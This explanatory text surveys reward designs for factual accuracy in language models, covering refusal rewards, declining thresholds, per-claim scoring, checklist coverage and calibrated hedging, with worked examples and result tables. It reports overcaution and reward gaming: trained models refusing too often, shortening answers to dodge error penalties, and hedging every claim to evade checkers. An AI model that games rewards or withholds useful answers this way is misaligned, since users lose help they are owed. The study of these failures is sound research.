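*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for abstaining to reinforcement learning. A right answer earns two points, a wrong answer loses one, and an explicit refusal earns one. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than refusing earns when p is above two thirds.

The full reward also includes a point for correct formatting and up to one point for the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a reference text supports. The score for supported claims can change how confident the model must be before answering earns a higher expected reward than refusing. If the reasoning behind an answer typically scores half a point more than the reasoning behind a refusal, that threshold is 50%.

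After training, a model with 7 billion parameters refused 40.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions, up from 20.3%, and its wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. These figures imply five right answers both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from replacing 61 wrong answers with refusals. That helps users, but the model still answered 178 questions and got 173 wrong. A model that applied the two-thirds threshold well would have declined nearly all of them.

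The refusal reward caused most of the change. Without the score for reasoning, wrong answers still fell to 60.7%. When Ren and colleagues scored refusals at −1, the same as wrong answers, the threshold dropped to zero. Refusals rose early in training, then fell as the model went back to guessing, and wrong answers ended at 78.7%. The model can also refuse too often. The released version declined most SimpleQA questions when Amatya and colleagues tested it.

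### Declining whole questions

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to always answer directly and then added a rule for declining. If the reward model's score for the best answer falls below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know." Developers can move the threshold without retraining the model. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions. A good answer is one that raters judged both plausible and supported.

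| Questions | Answered | Good answers | Bad answers | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no declining | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Natural Questions, declining the lowest-scoring | 70 | 63 | 7 | 90% |
| ELI5, no declining | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67% |
| ELI5, declining the lowest-scoring | 70 | 56 | 14 | 80% |

On ELI5, the system gave up about 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones. On Natural Questions, it gave up about 17 to avoid 13. That trade is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. These counts are rough because the test sets were small.

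The reward model's score was a better guide to which questions to decline than the probability the answering model assigned to its own answer. But the reward model learned to predict whether an answer was supported, not whether it was true, so it would probably accept the false answer that Red Bull gives you wings.

WebGPT could learn to hold back part of an answer because its demonstrations included answers that avoided the question. GopherCite's rule either shows or withholds the whole answer.

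### Why one threshold doesn't suit thirty claims

KnowRL was built for questions with one short answer. Suppose a biography has 30 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 30 are true is 21%, so a model that treats the whole biography as right or wrong and applies the two-thirds threshold would decline to write it, even though more than 28 of the claims would be true on average. To pass the threshold, each claim would need a 98.7% chance of being true.

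Scoring each claim makes more sense. Kang and colleagues give +2 for a true claim, −3 for a false one and nothing for a missing one, so including a claim raises the expected score when its chance of being true is above 60%. Suppose the model is 98% sure of 18 claims, 75% sure of six and 40% sure of the other six.

| What the model writes | Expected true claims | Expected false claims | Expected score |
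|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the 18 surest claims | 17.6 | 0.4 | 34.2 |
| The 24 claims above the threshold | 22.1 | 1.9 | 38.7 |
| All 30 claims | 24.5 | 5.5 | 32.7 |

Like factual precision, this rule treats all claims as equally important. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that errors in long answers should be measured by degree, but their formal argument counts any answer containing a falsehood as wrong.

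### Labelling the reliable parts

Luo and colleagues used the rewritten answers as training targets in a method they call calibration-aware generation, which separates what a model considers from what it tells the user. The trained model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then writes an answer based mainly on the reliable steps. The training data applies the threshold rule to these steps, labeling a step reliable if VeriScore finds support for a large enough share of its claims.

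In a second stage of training, each of the smaller models wrote its own reasoning, labels and answer, and learned to bring its probabilities for each next word closer to those of a stronger model. The table shows average F1 scores on five tests of long answers before this second stage.

| Model | Starting model | Trained to abstain | Reinforcement learning on VeriScore | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
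| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

The second stage raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 66.1 and the 8-billion-parameter model's to 70.6. The largest gains were on biographies, where Llama's score rose from 48.2 to 61.1. Leaving out unreliable material also made answers shorter, which cut generation time by up to 37%.

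The abstaining models did badly partly because an answer with no supported claims has an F1 of zero, so this test also gives no credit for "I don't know". The comparison shows that refusing whole questions loses a lot of useful information, but it doesn't show that every refusal was a mistake.

The labels also inherit VeriScore's errors, so the model may learn to drop facts that it knows well but that are hard to find online.

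### Paying for what the answer should contain

If a reward only penalizes errors, a model can avoid the penalty by saying little or nothing. Wang and colleagues saw this when they gave a model one point if every sentence in its answer was supported and zero otherwise. In early runs, an 8-billion-parameter model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so they had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge.

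To make omissions cost something, they used their checklists of required and optional points as a training reward. Their main version was

reward = 0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

Support is the all-or-nothing score just described, and coverage is the checklist score. Preference is 1 if a judging model picks the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The training set had 2,000 questions with a source document and 2,000 from real chatbot conversations. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four factuality tests. The last column gives results on a separate test of creative writing.

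| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
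| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, partly because the answers got shorter. If errors were independent across sentences, cutting the answers from 16 sentences to 11.7 would by itself have raised the share from 21% to about 32%. The model also won half as many comparisons in creative writing, so its caution carried over to a task that didn't need it.

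Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, with more than twice as many factual sentences and fewer than one answer in ten fully supported. The main version improved on the starting model in every column, though its gain in support was modest. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%. Rewarding support alone raised fully supported answers on that model to 51.2%, but coverage fell to 16.3%. Models did all the judging, and the tests used the same kind of checklist as the training.

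None of these rewards helped with biographies written from memory, where almost no answer was fully supported before or after training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the starting model knowing too little about the people. But a model that knows too little could still write less, and it may not have learned to do so because the support score was all-or-nothing.

If a checklist has five required points, covering one more adds 0.4 × 0.8/5, or 0.064, to the reward when the statement is right. A wrong statement loses the 0.5 for support, but only if the rest of the answer has no errors. When the rest is certain to be supported, including the point raises the expected reward only if the point is more than 89% likely to be right. That threshold falls to 61% when the rest has a 20% chance of being fully supported, and to 14% when the chance is 2%. A model whose answers nearly always contain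 an error therefore loses little expected reward by adding another. Scoring each claim separately would keep the penalty for each added error.

### Hedges that tell the reader something

A model can also keep a doubtful claim and mark it as doubtful. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, four of them false. If the model hedges all 20, a reader looking for the errors still has to check every claim. If it hedges only six, including three of the false ones, the reader can find three of the four errors by checking those six. A hedge is useful only if hedged claims are wrong more often than the others. InstructGPT wrote that nobody could predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin, which shows what happens when raters reward caution without checking whether the hedged claims are more likely to be wrong.

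Automatic checkers make it hard to train a model to hedge well. If a checker treats "probably born in 1912" as the same claim as "born in 1912", hedging doesn't change the reward. If it skips hedged claims, the model can avoid every penalty by hedging everything.

One approach is to have the model state a probability q for each claim and subtract (1 − q)² from its reward when the claim is true and q² when it is false. The expected penalty is smallest when q equals the claim's real chance of being true, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the model's expected reward. Kalai and colleagues point out that stating probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

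Any reward for honest hedging also has to outweigh raters' preference for assertive text. If raters choose the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, a reward model learns to score the hedged answer 0.41 points lower, so hedging raises the total score only if the reward for it is larger than that.
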